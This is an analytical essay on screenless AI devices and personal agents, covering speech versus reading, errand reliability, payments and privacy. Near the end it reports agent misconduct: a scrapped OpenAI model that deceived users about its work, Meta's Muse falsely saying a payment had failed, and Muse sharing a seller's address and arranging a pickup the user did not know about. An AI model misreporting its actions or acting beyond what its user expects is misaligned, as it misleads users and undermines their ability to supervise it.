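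Faster systems can also interrupt more. The experimental system in *Context Spanning* (2026) replied after an average of 0.06 seconds, faster than most people, but interrupted in 82 per cent of the recordings in which the speaker had only paused. Google's Gemini Live 2.5 took 1.3 seconds and interrupted in 31 per cent. The models in *D2* (2026) replied in 0.5 to 0.7 seconds and talked during roughly three-quarters to four-fifths of pauses. OpenAI says that GPT-Live waits while people think, and in OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) the language-tutoring company Speak reports almost 80 per cent fewer interruptions than with older systems. That figure comes from a customer in a sales announcement, but it fits the design, because a model that never has to treat silence as a signal should be less likely to interrupt.

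### Noise, accents and the television

Most of these measurements come from fairly quiet conditions. *τ-Voice* (2026) compared voice systems with text models on the same tasks. GPT-5 completed 85 per cent of them in text. The best voice system managed 51 per cent with studio-quality sound and American accents, and 38 per cent once the testers added background noise, a range of accents and more natural turn-taking. Results pooled from two runs differ somewhat but also fall, from 42 to 68 per cent in clean conditions to 29 to 43 per cent in realistic ones. Because the testers changed several things at once, these totals don't show how much of the loss was due to accents. For most of the systems, moving from text to clean speech lowered scores more than the noise and accents did.

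The most worrying result for a device that will sit in a living room comes from *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), which tested voice agents, including GPT-Live, on customer-service calls with different background sounds. Across all the systems, the agents completed 39 per cent of calls in quiet conditions, 41 per cent with street noise, 27 per cent with café chatter and 9 per cent with a television on. Some agents mistook the broadcast for the caller and answered it, while others stopped mid-reply.

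Some of the set-ups in that test had noise reduction switched off, and a purpose-built speaker should do better. Still, the test suggests that other people's speech is a harder problem than traffic noise, which a wearable like the Pin had to cope with. A home has less traffic noise but plenty of people talking.

### Talking aloud, in public and at home

Faster software does not make people comfortable talking to a gadget in front of others. When Wong wore the Pin around New York, a handful of people stared at it almost everywhere, which Wong found a little uncomfortable. Bystanders could also hear commands such as "Take a photo" and "Find me the nearest bar". The Pin's projector was partly a remedy, since it let wearers read from their palm when it would have been rude for the device to speak.

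The companies' accounts of their users suggest that voice works best when people are alone or have their hands full. OpenAI says that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT, including those who only dictate, and mentions hands-free help, language practice, bedtime stories and chats during the commute. Jesse Lyu told Fortune (2024) that the R1's users included truck drivers, who could press one button while driving, older people who found a button easier than apps, and doctors, who used it to translate for patients. In the doctors' case, everyone in the room is supposed to hear. The companies chose these examples, which do not show how often people avoid speaking to a device because someone else is there.

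A home speaker lets its owner avoid talking to a device in front of strangers, but it lacks an advantage of the 2024 devices that reviewers rarely mentioned. R1 owners held down a button while talking, which marked exactly when a request began and ended and showed who was making it. People usually talk to a home speaker from across the room, with no button in reach. OpenAI has not explained how its device will detect that someone is addressing it.

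*An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests part of this problem. While the model is speaking, the benchmark plays background speech or a third person talking to the user, and records whether the model keeps talking or responds to the interruption. OpenAI ran similar tests on GPT-Live and says the model is better than earlier ones at focusing on the user's voice when others are talking nearby.

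But a family speaker has more than one user. If a parent asks for a seven o'clock alarm and a teenager calls out "make it eight", the teenager could be correcting the request, joking or talking to someone else. A device that follows only the first voice will sometimes ignore legitimate requests, but if it responds to every voice, it will sometimes act on speech from the television. The reported camera might help by showing who is facing the device, though it would reduce privacy somewhat.

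Being overheard is also a different problem at home. A spouse or flatmate is more likely than a stranger on a train to remember what they hear. OpenAI's speaker reportedly draws on its owner's emails and responds to messages, so everyone in the room would hear an answer about a medical appointment or a surprise party. Pin owners could switch to headphones or read the projection. An owner of OpenAI's speaker could carry it into another room or ask ChatGPT on a phone. Neither helps if the speaker starts the conversation, as reports of a more "proactive" device suggest it might, because the owner can't check who is listening first.

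## Getting answers without a screen

OpenAI's speaker would have to say its answers aloud, even if it replied instantly and never made a mistake. Speech works well for a sentence or two and worse as answers get longer. Asking is easier than listening, because a dozen-word request takes about five seconds to say and the user knows what they want. The answer may run to hundreds of words, and the user can't tell in advance which of them matter.

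### Listening and reading

People talk more slowly than they read. Brysbaert and Vantieghem (2023), in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*, timed 94 Dutch speakers. On average they read silently at 252 words a minute, talked at 176 to 180, and read aloud at 160. Reading aloud is the closest human equivalent to what a voice assistant does. For English, Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and estimated that people silently read non-fiction at 238 words a minute. *Return-sweep saccades in oral reading* gives about 150 for conversation.

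The limit seems to be how fast people talk, since they can understand much faster speech. Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues (2021), in *A Lingering Question Addressed*, played recordings at different speeds and found that comprehension held up at 270 words a minute and fell steeply at 315. The same people read matching texts at 269 words a minute. An assistant could therefore talk nearly twice as fast as a person and still be understood, at least by someone giving it their full attention.

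Besides the difference in speed, listeners lose control of the pace. If they miss a word, they have to ask for it again instead of glancing back at it as a reader would. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) cites research showing that people tend to recall less after listening than after reading, and that for some listeners, hearing a passage again helped less than rereading it.

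In *Hear Me Out*, Roy, Balayn and colleagues (2023) asked 49 people to judge whether short passages answered a question, and gave half of them text and the other half audio. With passages of about 25 words, listeners took 17 seconds and readers 14, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. With passages of about 140 words, listeners took 45 seconds and readers 22. The listeners were about as accurate overall as the readers and reported less frustration. They couldn't speed up the audio or skip ahead, which made the time gap wider than it had to be.

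Among people who listened to the passages, those who did well on a test of ignoring distractions judged 70.5 per cent correctly, compared with 59.5 per cent for those who did badly. Easily distracted people who read the passages got 70 per cent right. That matters for a device that will speak in rooms where people are talking.

A voice assistant therefore needs to be brief, and OpenAI's has not always been. In *Not the Same Protector* (2026), the median answer from OpenAI's GPT was 113 words by voice, or about 45 seconds at conversational speed, compared with 118 in text. Anthropic's Claude cut its answers from 217 words in text to 76 by voice. The test covered how chatbots step in to protect users, so answers about the weather are probably shorter. OpenAI can also change the length in software. Cutting words may not be enough, though, because writing that is easy to read isn't always easy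 to follow by ear. *Listenability of Synthetic Speech* (2026) mentions a proposal to add a step that rewrites a model's text for listening before the device says it.

### Ten restaurants

Suppose someone asks for a place to eat nearby and the assistant finds ten, with 25 words on each. The 250-word list takes 100 seconds to hear at 150 words a minute. Reading all of it at 238 words a minute would take 63 seconds, but readers save much more time by skipping. Someone who wants Thai food can scan the list for it, and even reading the first five words of every entry would take only about 13 seconds. If the Thai restaurant is seventh, a listener has to hear about six others first.

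Comparing results is harder still, because a listener can't look from one to another as a reader can. To compare the second restaurant with the seventh, a listener has to remember the second for 40 seconds before the seventh comes up, or spend another 20 seconds hearing both again. The order may also sway the choice. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) notes a possible bias towards the first and last results in a spoken list. Roy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people either read or heard five search results. The listeners were as good as the readers at finding the best result but worse at ranking them. Speech may be good enough for finding one decent restaurant but poor for weighing up several.

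Instead of reading out all ten, a sensible assistant could ask what the person felt like eating and then describe two places, which would take 20 seconds. Wong, who found Yelp and Google Maps reviews overwhelming, was relieved to have the AI Pin simply recommend somewhere. This is the best answer to the restaurant problem, and it has become more convincing as language models have improved, but it leaves the choosing to the device. A user who hears two names doesn't know which eight the assistant dropped, or whether it dropped them because it misunderstood "cheap". The user has to trust the device, and neither of the 2024 gadgets earned that trust. More basically, the Pin couldn't give Wong directions to the place it recommended.

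### What speech is good for

Long and Chilton interviewed 15 users of Amazon's Alexa for *Challenges and Opportunities for the Design of Smart Speakers* (2023). Eight of them found it useful for small requests while they were busy with something else, such as checking the weather while getting dressed. In one example, someone looking after a sick dog needs to know whether a plant is poisonous. Asking aloud is quicker than finding a phone, and the person can keep watching the dog.

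The table sorts some common jobs by how well speech alone can deliver the result.

| Job | Speech alone | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a timer | Good | A chime is enough of an answer |
| Playing a particular song | Good | The user hears at once whether it is the right one |
| Getting one short fact | Good | The answer fits in a sentence |
| Following a recipe | Good for the next step, poor for an overview | The cook's hands are busy, but the cook can't look ahead |
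| Finding a place on a map | Poor | Words describe shapes and distances badly |
| Comparing products | Poor | The user has to remember the earlier ones |
| Editing a message | Poor | The user has to remember the draft and describe where to change it |
| Looking at pictures | Useless | A description is no substitute for seeing them |
| Checking a purchase | Poor | The item, size, price and address all have to be right |

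Designers can make some jobs easier to do without a screen by breaking them into small steps. Spoken directions work well in a car because the driver needs only the next turn. Dezeen's *Seven portable AI devices* (2024) describes the Terra, a pocket compass that guides walkers with an arrow and vibrations instead of a map. Comparing and editing are harder to break up because the user needs to see several things at once.

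A device can also do an easy job badly. Eleven of the 15 Alexa users told Long and Chilton about frustrating experiences with simple tasks. One asked about the weather, got a forecast for each of the next seven days, and yelled at Alexa to stop. In a review quoted by ZDNET, David Pierce of The Verge found that the AI Pin couldn't set timers or alarms. These are among the jobs that speech does best, so adding them would have been a more urgent fix than changing the projector or adding a screen.

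### The Pin's projector

Humane included a palm projector to make up for the limits of speech. According to Wong, Humane meant it for brief use, when it would be awkward for the Pin to speak aloud or when the wearer needed to check something, such as how a photo had come out. Wearers needed to check their photos because the Pin had no viewfinder, and most of Wong's photos were tilted or aimed too low.

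The projector drew a menu at 720p resolution, as 9to5Google's *Humane Ai Pin’s laser display looks tedious to navigate* explained before the release. Wearers tilted a hand to highlight a button, touched thumb to forefinger to select it, and closed the hand to go back. Each time they attached the Pin to their clothes, they had to enter a passcode by moving the hand nearer or farther away to pick each number, which CNET's *Humane AI Hands-On* called a hassle.

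CNET's reviewer found the display "nearly useless outdoors in normal sunlight" and had to shade the projection to make out any text. The reviewers in Gizmodo's roundup had the same trouble in the sun. Even indoors, the text could be hard to read because the letters bent and shifted on the palm. Cult of Mac read the reviews and found nobody who said they liked the gesture controls. Most reviewers complained that the gestures were hard to master, and Wong needed about five days to get good at them. Humane offered no phone app, so users had to connect to Wi-Fi by pinching through the settings and then dictating the password or scanning a QR code.

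The Pin's failure outdoors doesn't rule out projection at home, where sunlight would matter much less. Its gesture controls are better evidence of what goes wrong, because the wearer's hand had to be both the screen and the pointer, and any movement that selected something could also disturb the text. Projecting onto a wall or a table would avoid that problem.

### The R1's screen

Rabbit promised a device built around natural language rather than apps and screens, and Dezeen compared using it to talking into a walkie-talkie. The R1 still had a touchscreen, with cards to scroll through. Humane and Rabbit both promoted speech as the future, but decided before launch that it needed some visual support. OpenAI would be taking a bigger risk than either company if its speaker displays nothing to read.

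This is only modest evidence against voice-only design. A company may add a screen for other reasons, such as showing what the camera sees. A display also can't correct a wrong answer, as the R1's reviews showed. Comparing the same assistant with and without a screen would be more informative. *Souffleur* (Wolter, Benjamin and Elmqvist, 2026) cites a 40-day trial that did this with older adults. The touchscreen version lowered their workload, although most answers were still spoken.

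Showing more on a screen isn't necessarily better. In a driving simulator study that Wolter and colleagues also cite, a display with only key words was rated more usable than two richer ones. They tested a similar idea with 48 people who talked to an AI on their phones. Some saw an ordinary transcript, and others saw the conversation condensed into a few headlines. The two groups didn't differ reliably in how well they followed the conversation, resumed it after an interruption or remembered it. But the study could have detected only a large difference, and it didn't test people while they were doing something else, when a quick glance would help most. If a few words are enough, a very small screen could provide much of the benefit of a larger one.

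### Knowing what to ask

Screens also help people find out what a device can do. *Conversational User Interfaces for Blind Knowledge Workers* (2020) cites the researcher Yankelovich, who in 1996 compared speech systems to command lines, the text-only controls of early computers. Both hide their functions from anyone who doesn't already know about them, a problem designers call discoverability. For example, someone who doesn't know that an office printer has a built-in stapler won't ask to use it.

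Nine of the 15 people in Long and Chilton's interviews struggled with it, even though the users had owned Alexa for about four years on average. They thought Alexa had many useful features but felt stuck with the basic ones. Amazon had tried to help by having Alexa suggest features after carrying out a request, but users strongly disliked this because it got in their way. Amazon also ran a store for add-ons called skills, but five of the users didn't know the add-ons by that name. None of the users had heard of Brief Mode, a setting that would have reduced the chatter they complained about. The sample was small and fairly young, and the interviews took place in 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

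Language models have solved part of this problem, since users no longer need to know the name of a skill or the exact wording of a command. When the Pin worked, Wong could ask it for "a kickass anthem" and get AC/DC. Users can also ask the assistant what it can do, but a spoken list of features has the same drawbacks as a spoken list of restaurants.

Fluent speech may make the opposite mistake more common. Yankelovich warned that once people start talking to a machine, they assume it has abilities it lacks. On a phone, users can see when an app has no button for a task, but a speaker's owner may find out that it can't do something only after asking. OpenAI reportedly wants its speaker to be proactive, so it could suggest features when they would help, though Alexa's suggestions show how easily this becomes a nuisance.

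### Lights, movement and the phone

OpenAI's speaker will have lights that come on when it is listening and parts that move when it is responding, according to TechSpot's summary of Bloomberg's August report. Signals like these are useful. When Wolter and colleagues tried recorders that gave no feedback, they felt pressure to keep talking to fill the silence. A light or a movement can show that the device is awake, that it is working on something or that a message is waiting. People notice movement at the edge of their vision when they would miss a change of colour.

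But these signals can carry very little information. A light with eight patterns can convey one of eight messages, and only to an owner who has learned them. It can't give the name of a restaurant or the price of a flight. People may also misread a signal that has no label. In early trials of the *Souffleur* display, a user mistook a bar meant to show something else for a measure of understanding.

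A light also cannot show what the device heard. It comes on even if the device mishears a singer's name. A phone can display the words for the user to correct, while a speaker has to repeat them. For a song, a short confirmation such as "Playing Avril Lavigne" is enough, but hearing a long email read back takes as long as listening to any other long answer.

The obvious remedy is to send longer results to a phone. OpenAI hasn't said whether its speaker will do this, but many buyers will already have the ChatGPT app, which could show a map or shortlist while the speaker gives a one-sentence summary. Meta's Ray-Ban glasses without a display already worked this way in 2024, letting people hear answers or view them in an app, Dezeen reported.

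A device meant to replace the phone, as Humane hoped the Pin eventually would, can't depend on a phone to show its answers. A companion device such as a home speaker can reasonably leave some jobs to the phone, but those jobs include shopping and planning a trip, where a good assistant could save people the most time. If those jobs usually end on the phone, many people will start them there too. The speaker would then have to justify its price mainly with the jobs in the top half of the table, which a much cheaper speaker can also do.

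### The case for leaving out the screen

The best argument for a screenless device is that phones give people much more than they asked for. Someone picks up a phone to check the weather, sees a notification and is still scrolling ten minutes later. The designer Taiyo (2024), in *The 'worst product ever' has a lot to admire*, describes this as a habit loop of cue, routine and reward, and argues that a device without a screen can help people break it. Taiyo agrees with critics that the Pin cost too much and did too little, but thinks other designers should copy its aim. Siegler, in *Most of the time, nothing happens*, points out that even Pierce, who reviewed the Pin savagely for The Verge, saw some merit in the idea of an alternative to the phone.

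Some evidence suggests that speech interfaces can require less of people's attention. Long and Chilton connect the successful uses of Alexa with "calm technology", the idea that a device should require as little attention as possible. Their example is a kettle, which someone can fill and then forget until it whistles. A spoken timer works much the same way. Wong enjoyed getting a quick answer from the Pin and going back to the real world, but saw the irony of buying another gadget to use a phone less.

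Unlike short commands, long conversations with an AI assistant keep people from concentrating freely on what they're doing, even though neither requires looking at a screen. Wolter and colleagues cite a study on real roads in which talking at length with an assistant put about as much load on drivers as a hands-free phone call, which is known to impair driving in simulators.

OpenAI's reported plans only partly fit the argument for calm devices. A speaker that sets a timer and goes quiet would fit it well, but the reports also describe free-flowing conversations, moving parts that give the device personality, and a more proactive assistant. A movement that catches the eye from across the room can interrupt someone just as a notification does. A home speaker also can't reduce how much people scroll when they are out.

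Someone would have to measure whether households that own the device pick up their phones less often to know whether it reduces distraction. The Alexa interviews don't show whether this would happen, and one suggests it might not. A user tried asking Alexa for songs, got tired of waiting for it to recognise them, and went back to playing music from a phone.

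## Carrying out tasks with the user's data

A screenless device gains more than a phone does from being able to complete tasks, because it then has less to read aloud. If it can choose a suitable restaurant and book a table, for example, the user doesn't have to listen to a list of ten. Rabbit marketed the R1 on this ability in January 2024 and delivered very little of it that spring. AI agents can now do many of the tasks Rabbit described, but they reached the public through phone apps, which Rabbit had hoped to make unnecessary.

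### What an errand requires

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, lists some errands for Dots, the company's personal agents. In one, a store has cut the price of a television by $300 since a customer bought it a few weeks ago. The agent notices, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the customer approves.

Such an errand first requires access to the customer's accounts. The agent might have to find the receipt in their email and sign in to their store account. It then needs a way to operate the store's service. Some companies offer connectors, which let outside software send them requests directly in a fixed format. Without a connector, an agent can open the website in a browser and click through it as a person would. In principle this works on almost any site, but a redesigned page or an unexpected pop-up can disrupt the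 agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an earlier agent that used both methods, with connectors for services such as Google Drive and a browser on a remote computer for everything else.

The agent also has to check its work, because it may have picked the wrong television from the order history or clicked a button that did nothing. It needs permission to read the customer's email and to ask for money in their name. Mistakes in these tasks are more serious than wrong answers, because a customer whose agent books the wrong flight may have to pay for it.

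### Rabbit's large action model

Rabbit promised in its launch statement that the large action model (LAM) would copy what people do in apps "both reliably and quickly". The start-up had $30 million and could hardly persuade hundreds of companies to build connectors for a device that nobody owned yet, so it made sense to operate the apps through their ordinary screens. But the software then had to handle menus and buttons that those companies had designed for people and could change at any time.

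After the launch presentation, the market research firm Forrester wrote about the LAM in *rabbit's r1 Personal AI Device (PAD)*, saying it was "not sure what that actually is". It also doubted that people would train the device to do new tasks, since few of them use even the shortcuts that phones already offer. Training would be worthwhile only for tasks that someone repeats often. Rabbit's most ambitious example, researching and booking a trip, is a poor fit for training because most people do it a few times a year and want something different each time.

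When the R1 shipped, the LAM could operate four services: Spotify for music, Uber for rides, DoorDash for food and Midjourney for generated images. Fortune reported that Rabbit had released more than 20 software updates by November 2024, including a second version of the LAM that the company said could use any website. That month Rabbit introduced Teach mode, which let owners demonstrate a task for the software to repeat.

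If the original LAM could learn any interface by watching people use it, Rabbit should have been able to add many more services quickly. The company may have had other reasons for holding some back, as it did with travel booking, but launching with four suggests that each one took a good deal of separate work. Even a working service didn't help when the R1 misunderstood the user's goal, as when it opened DoorDash for a reviewer who had asked what to see and eat in Paris.

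A dispute followed about whether buyers needed the device at all. On 30 April 2024, Android Authority's *Rabbit R1, a thing that should just be an app* (2024) reported that a single Android app ran the R1's entire interface. A tipster gave the site's staff a copy, which they installed on a Pixel 6a, an ordinary Google phone. The phone's volume-up key replaced the R1's button. They set up the app, created a rabbithole account and asked the assistant a question, as they would on an R1. They did not try Spotify or the camera functions, and they expected some of these to fail because the app lacked permissions that only a phone's maker can grant.

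Rabbit replied within hours in a statement from its founder, Jesse Lyu, that "rabbit r1 is not an Android app." Lyu said the operating system and the LAM ran in the cloud, together with a heavily customised version of Android's open-source code on the device, so an unofficial copy of the app could not reach Rabbit's service. He also warned that criminals were known to publish bootleg apps that steal data. Android Authority answered that it had never questioned where the AI ran, and said in a follow-up that it wasn't trying to gloat about getting Rabbit's services to work on a regular phone.

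The use of Android was never much of a scandal. Most touchscreen devices not made by Apple run on Android's open-source code, and Emerge Tools, which makes software for analysing apps, pointed out that you can't judge their quality from this. Emerge Tools examined what was allegedly the same file and identified it as a launcher, the program that runs a device's home screen.

Lyu was right that the important work happened in the cloud, but this supported the critics' case more than Rabbit's. If Rabbit's servers interpreted requests and carried them out, any phone with a microphone could send those requests. The R1's hardware added a convenient button, a swivelling camera and a design that people liked, but none of these made it better at tasks such as ordering dinner.

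Humane's AI Pin had a more basic problem in that it had few services to operate. David Pierce of The Verge found that it couldn't set a timer, and he couldn't get it to add an event to a calendar or report what was already there. Humane had promised that its Cosmos software would pick the right service for each request, but at launch there were too few services for owners to judge how well it did this.

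### Why long errands fail

Ordering dinner might take eight steps: understanding the request, opening the service, finding the restaurant, choosing the dish, setting the options, entering the address, selecting a card and placing the order. If an assistant gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it gets all eight right only 66 per cent of the time (0.95⁸), so about one order in three goes wrong. At 99 per cent a step, it succeeds 92 per cent of the time.

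| Success at each step | 4 steps | 8 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 12% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 36% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98% |

This is one reason why a gadget that impresses people by completing an errand once in a demonstration can disappoint owners, who need it to work nearly every time. It also explains how agents could go from useless to useful within a couple of years. Raising the success rate of each step from 95 to 99 per cent cuts the number of failed dinner orders from 34 in a hundred to 8.

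The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that any failed step makes the whole task fail. Real agents can notice an error and try again. If the assistant in the example caught every failed step and retried it once, with the same 95 per cent chance of success, it would complete 98 per cent of the dinners. If it caught only half the failures, it would complete 81 per cent, so better checking can raise the completion rate as much as a better model can.

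An agent can safely retry a search, but retrying a payment risks charging the user twice. Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), an AI-written French summary of a test by The Information, describes a journalist asking Muse, Meta's personal agent, to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica. Muse reported that the payment had failed and that the card had not been charged, but the payment had gone through. After the journalist showed it a screenshot of the charge, Muse produced a confirmation number, but it had made two separate bookings for the same stay, and the hotel's staff had to cancel one. The summary does not explain what caused the second booking, but a false error message could lead an agent to retry a payment that had already gone through.

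### Dots and Muse

Meta and OpenAI both launched personal agents in September 2026. Meta's agent, Muse, is free. *4 major reasons you won’t catch me using Meta’s Muse* (Grush, 2026) describes it as an assistant that works in the background around the clock and has deeper control of apps and systems than its rivals. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, are part of ChatGPT, and each has its own computer in the cloud, according to *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026). They can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots at first required a $100-a-month subscription, but that on 2 December OpenAI opened them to customers paying $20.

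Early testers were much happier than the R1's reviewers. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises a trial by Casey Newton of Platformer. Newton's agent turned down a radio interview that clashed with another appointment. It also helped fill in a form for an insurance broker by finding the office lease, looking things up on city websites and checking budget documents. Rabbit had promised errands of this length, but the R1 was far from able to do them at launch. Radochia (2026), in *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, found Muse "actually pretty good". Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, was sceptical of agents until Dots began to send useful observations unprompted. These are the impressions of three journalists after short trials, and Newton described the testing as limited.

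OpenAI has tried to measure the same thing more systematically. OpenAI's *LifeVal* is a test of how well AI helps people with everyday jobs such as finding childcare and dealing with government paperwork. OpenAI chose the 169 tasks with the help of surveys of how people spend their time, and asked 3,995 people which jobs they would want an assistant to do. The tasks include a food-assistance application in Texas and a booking for a show in Ann Arbor. Park (2026), in *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, extracted the scores from OpenAI's charts:

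| Model | Release | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 80.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 80.6% |

Three-quarters of the improvement came with a single release in March, and progress has slowed since. Letting GPT-6 Astra think for as long as it can raises the score only to 82.5 per cent, at an estimated cost of about $20 per attempt. Park points out that OpenAI averages a "reward" for each attempt, which may include partial credit, so the scores are not the share of errands completed. OpenAI has not published the full task list or grading method, so outsiders cannot check the results or test Muse in the same way. The company also used LifeVal to decide what to improve, which may make its models look better on the test than they are in daily life.

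The scores may be generous, and they still leave a lot of room for error. An agent that earns 80 per cent of the available credit is a great help to someone who reviews its work, but it cannot yet be trusted to run an errand unsupervised. As far as OpenAI has described the tests, the instructions were typed, and the τ-Voice comparison showed that spoken instructions are harder for agents. GPT-Live is newer than most systems in that comparison and may narrow the gap between voice and text.

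An agent may also misreport its own work. The day before OpenAI presented Dots, it announced that it had scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Dots launched on the older GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned. Honesty matters even more on a speaker without a screen, because the user hears only what the agent reports and can't open the order page to check, as they could on a phone.

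Permission is also harder to define than a yes or no, because an agent could stay within its permissions and still do something the user does not expect. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reports that Matt Robb used Muse to sell something on Facebook Marketplace. Muse negotiated a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that anyone was coming. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or relied on an authorisation that Robb had already given.

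### Shops that refuse agents

Some companies block AI agents, which then can't complete any step that requires those companies' sites, however capable the model. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site almost immediately, and that United Airlines announced a policy restricting agents in November. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the financial firms Schwab and JPMorgan are also blocking agents.

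Rabbit's original plan would have run into the same resistance, since it depended on operating other companies' websites without their help. OpenAI has more to offer those companies, because more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week and a shop that blocks its agents may lose sales. OpenAI has published a guide for businesses on letting agents through their firewalls. It is also working with several firms that detect payment fraud, because their systems sometimes mistake an agent's purchase for a thief's.

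OpenAI's size may help it overcome obstacles that would have stopped Rabbit, but its hardware doesn't help. A website that blocks a Dot sent from a phone would presumably also block one sent from a speaker.

### The remedy already runs on phones

The progress of Dots and Muse suggests that better models are fixing the software problems that kept the R1 from running errands in 2024. The R1's failure showed that Rabbit's software wasn't good enough, though people sometimes took it as proof that no assistant could do the job. If OpenAI connects Dots to its speaker, which it has not announced, the device could launch with abilities that the R1 lacked when it went on sale.

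But those abilities would not be a reason to buy the speaker, because anyone with a $20 subscription already has them in the ChatGPT app, where Dots sit in the bottom row of the main screen. Forrester predicted in 2024 that smartphones would come to do much of what the R1 promised. It expected Apple and Google to improve their own assistants, whereas Dots and Muse come from companies that don't make the leading phones. That difference matters little to someone deciding whether to buy a gadget.

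Rabbit seems to have reached a similar conclusion. In September 2026 it described the R1 on its website as "a native physical way into OS3", its newer agent software, and advertised the $199 price as including unlimited conversations, translation and voice recordings, none of which involves running errands for the user.

A phone is also better suited to supervising an agent. The table compares how an owner could meet each requirement of an errand.

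| Requirement | R1 at launch | Dots on a phone | OpenAI's reported speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to accounts | The owner signed in through a website | The owner connects apps or uses a password manager | It could use the same connections |
| Operating services | Four services, through Rabbit's computers | Many services, through a cloud computer | It could use the same cloud computer |
| Checking the result | On the small touchscreen | In a view that shows tasks and lets the user stop them | By listening, or on a phone |
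| Permission to buy | On the small touchscreen | By face or fingerprint, after seeing the items and total | Unknown |

The last row is the most awkward for OpenAI. In November the company released a payment system for its agents. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as requiring "a security check for every purchase". The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network issues a substitute number for the payment, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card number.

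This design makes sense for a phone, but a speaker has no screen to show the items, and no report mentions a fingerprint reader. The device could use its camera to recognise the owner's face, but the owner would still have to approve an order after only hearing it described. The simplest solution is to send the request to a phone for approval.

Users may not always have to approve every purchase. Steele quotes OpenAI as saying that users will eventually delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time. Someone could then let the speaker reorder up to $50 of groceries a week and never look at a checkout page. This would suit a screenless device well, but agents would have to make fewer mistakes than they do now, since nobody would review each order.

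### Fadell's case for a device

Tony Fadell has offered another reason for OpenAI to make hardware, though he was inferring the company's motives from outside. Fadell led the development of the iPod, helped create the iPhone and founded the thermostat maker Nest Labs. In an interview with Edwards (2026), in *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device*, he argued that AI companies "cannot get contextual information out of the phone" because of Apple's privacy rules, so OpenAI has to "recreate the GPS, the microphones, the speakers, the cameras" in its own product. In his view, more context means better and faster answers, which is why rumours about OpenAI mention a phone, a pendant, a pen and a speaker. He pictured a smartphone without a screen that sends what it senses to AI agents, perhaps through the owner's phone.

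His description of Apple's rules is too sweeping. An iPhone app can use the microphone, camera and GPS if the owner agrees, and ChatGPT users already talk to the app and show it things. Apple mainly restricts what an app can do when the owner isn't using it. An app can follow the phone's location in the background and continue a sound recording that the owner started, but it normally loses access to the camera as soon as the owner leaves the app. It also cannot read other apps' messages or notifications.

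| Information | ChatGPT on an iPhone | OpenAI's reported speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Location away from home | Yes, with permission | No |
| Sound | With permission, once the owner starts a recording or conversation | Possibly at any time |
| Pictures | With permission, while the app is open | Possibly at any time |
| Email and calendar | Yes, if the owner connects the accounts | Yes, if the owner connects the accounts |
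| Notifications from other apps | No | Possibly, if it pairs with the phone |

The last row supports Fadell. Apple lets Bluetooth accessories such as sports watches receive an iPhone's notifications if the owner agrees, so a gadget may get information that an app on the same phone can't. Android is less strict and lets apps read notifications with permission. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) notes that Muse and Dots can reach emails, logins and calendar events, and that some agents report on a phone's notifications.

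A narrower version of Fadell's argument therefore holds. OpenAI needs a device to see and hear a room all day without anyone opening an app, though not to obtain sensor data in general. A home speaker would do this but would not provide GPS readings from the owner's commute, so his argument is a better explanation for a pendant than for the speaker OpenAI reportedly plans to sell first.

The 2024 devices are a partial test of the idea that context improves answers. Humane controlled both the Pin's hardware and its operating system, so Apple's rules did not restrict it, and it gave the Pin a camera and several other sensors. The Pin still described trees outside a window whose blinds were down. Extra data did not help because the model misinterpreted the data it already had. Today's models understand images far better, so OpenAI could get more from the same sensors than Humane did.

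What OpenAI stands to gain, as Fadell explained it, would not necessarily benefit the buyer. Apple's restrictions exist to protect the same people who would buy the speaker. OpenAI advertises Dots for errands such as catching an increase in an internet bill, watching for apartments within a budget, and rearranging volunteers' shifts after a scheduling conflict. An agent can do all of these with email, a calendar and the web, without a camera in the kitchen.

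A speaker with a camera might also warn a cook that the onions are burning, and one with voice recognition could distinguish a parent's request from a child's. A phone propped up in the kitchen can do some of this for free, but only after someone has set it up. The extra context is worth having if the device can notice something useful when nobody would have thought to ask, but OpenAI has not shown an example of this.

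### Cameras, keys and email

Humane made more effort on privacy than its reputation suggests. The Pin listened only when its wearer pressed it, and a separate chip controlled its warning light, which Humane called the Trust Light. The company said the Pin would shut down if anyone tampered with the light. People nearby who knew what the light meant could therefore tell when the Pin was recording, but not where the recording went or who would see it.

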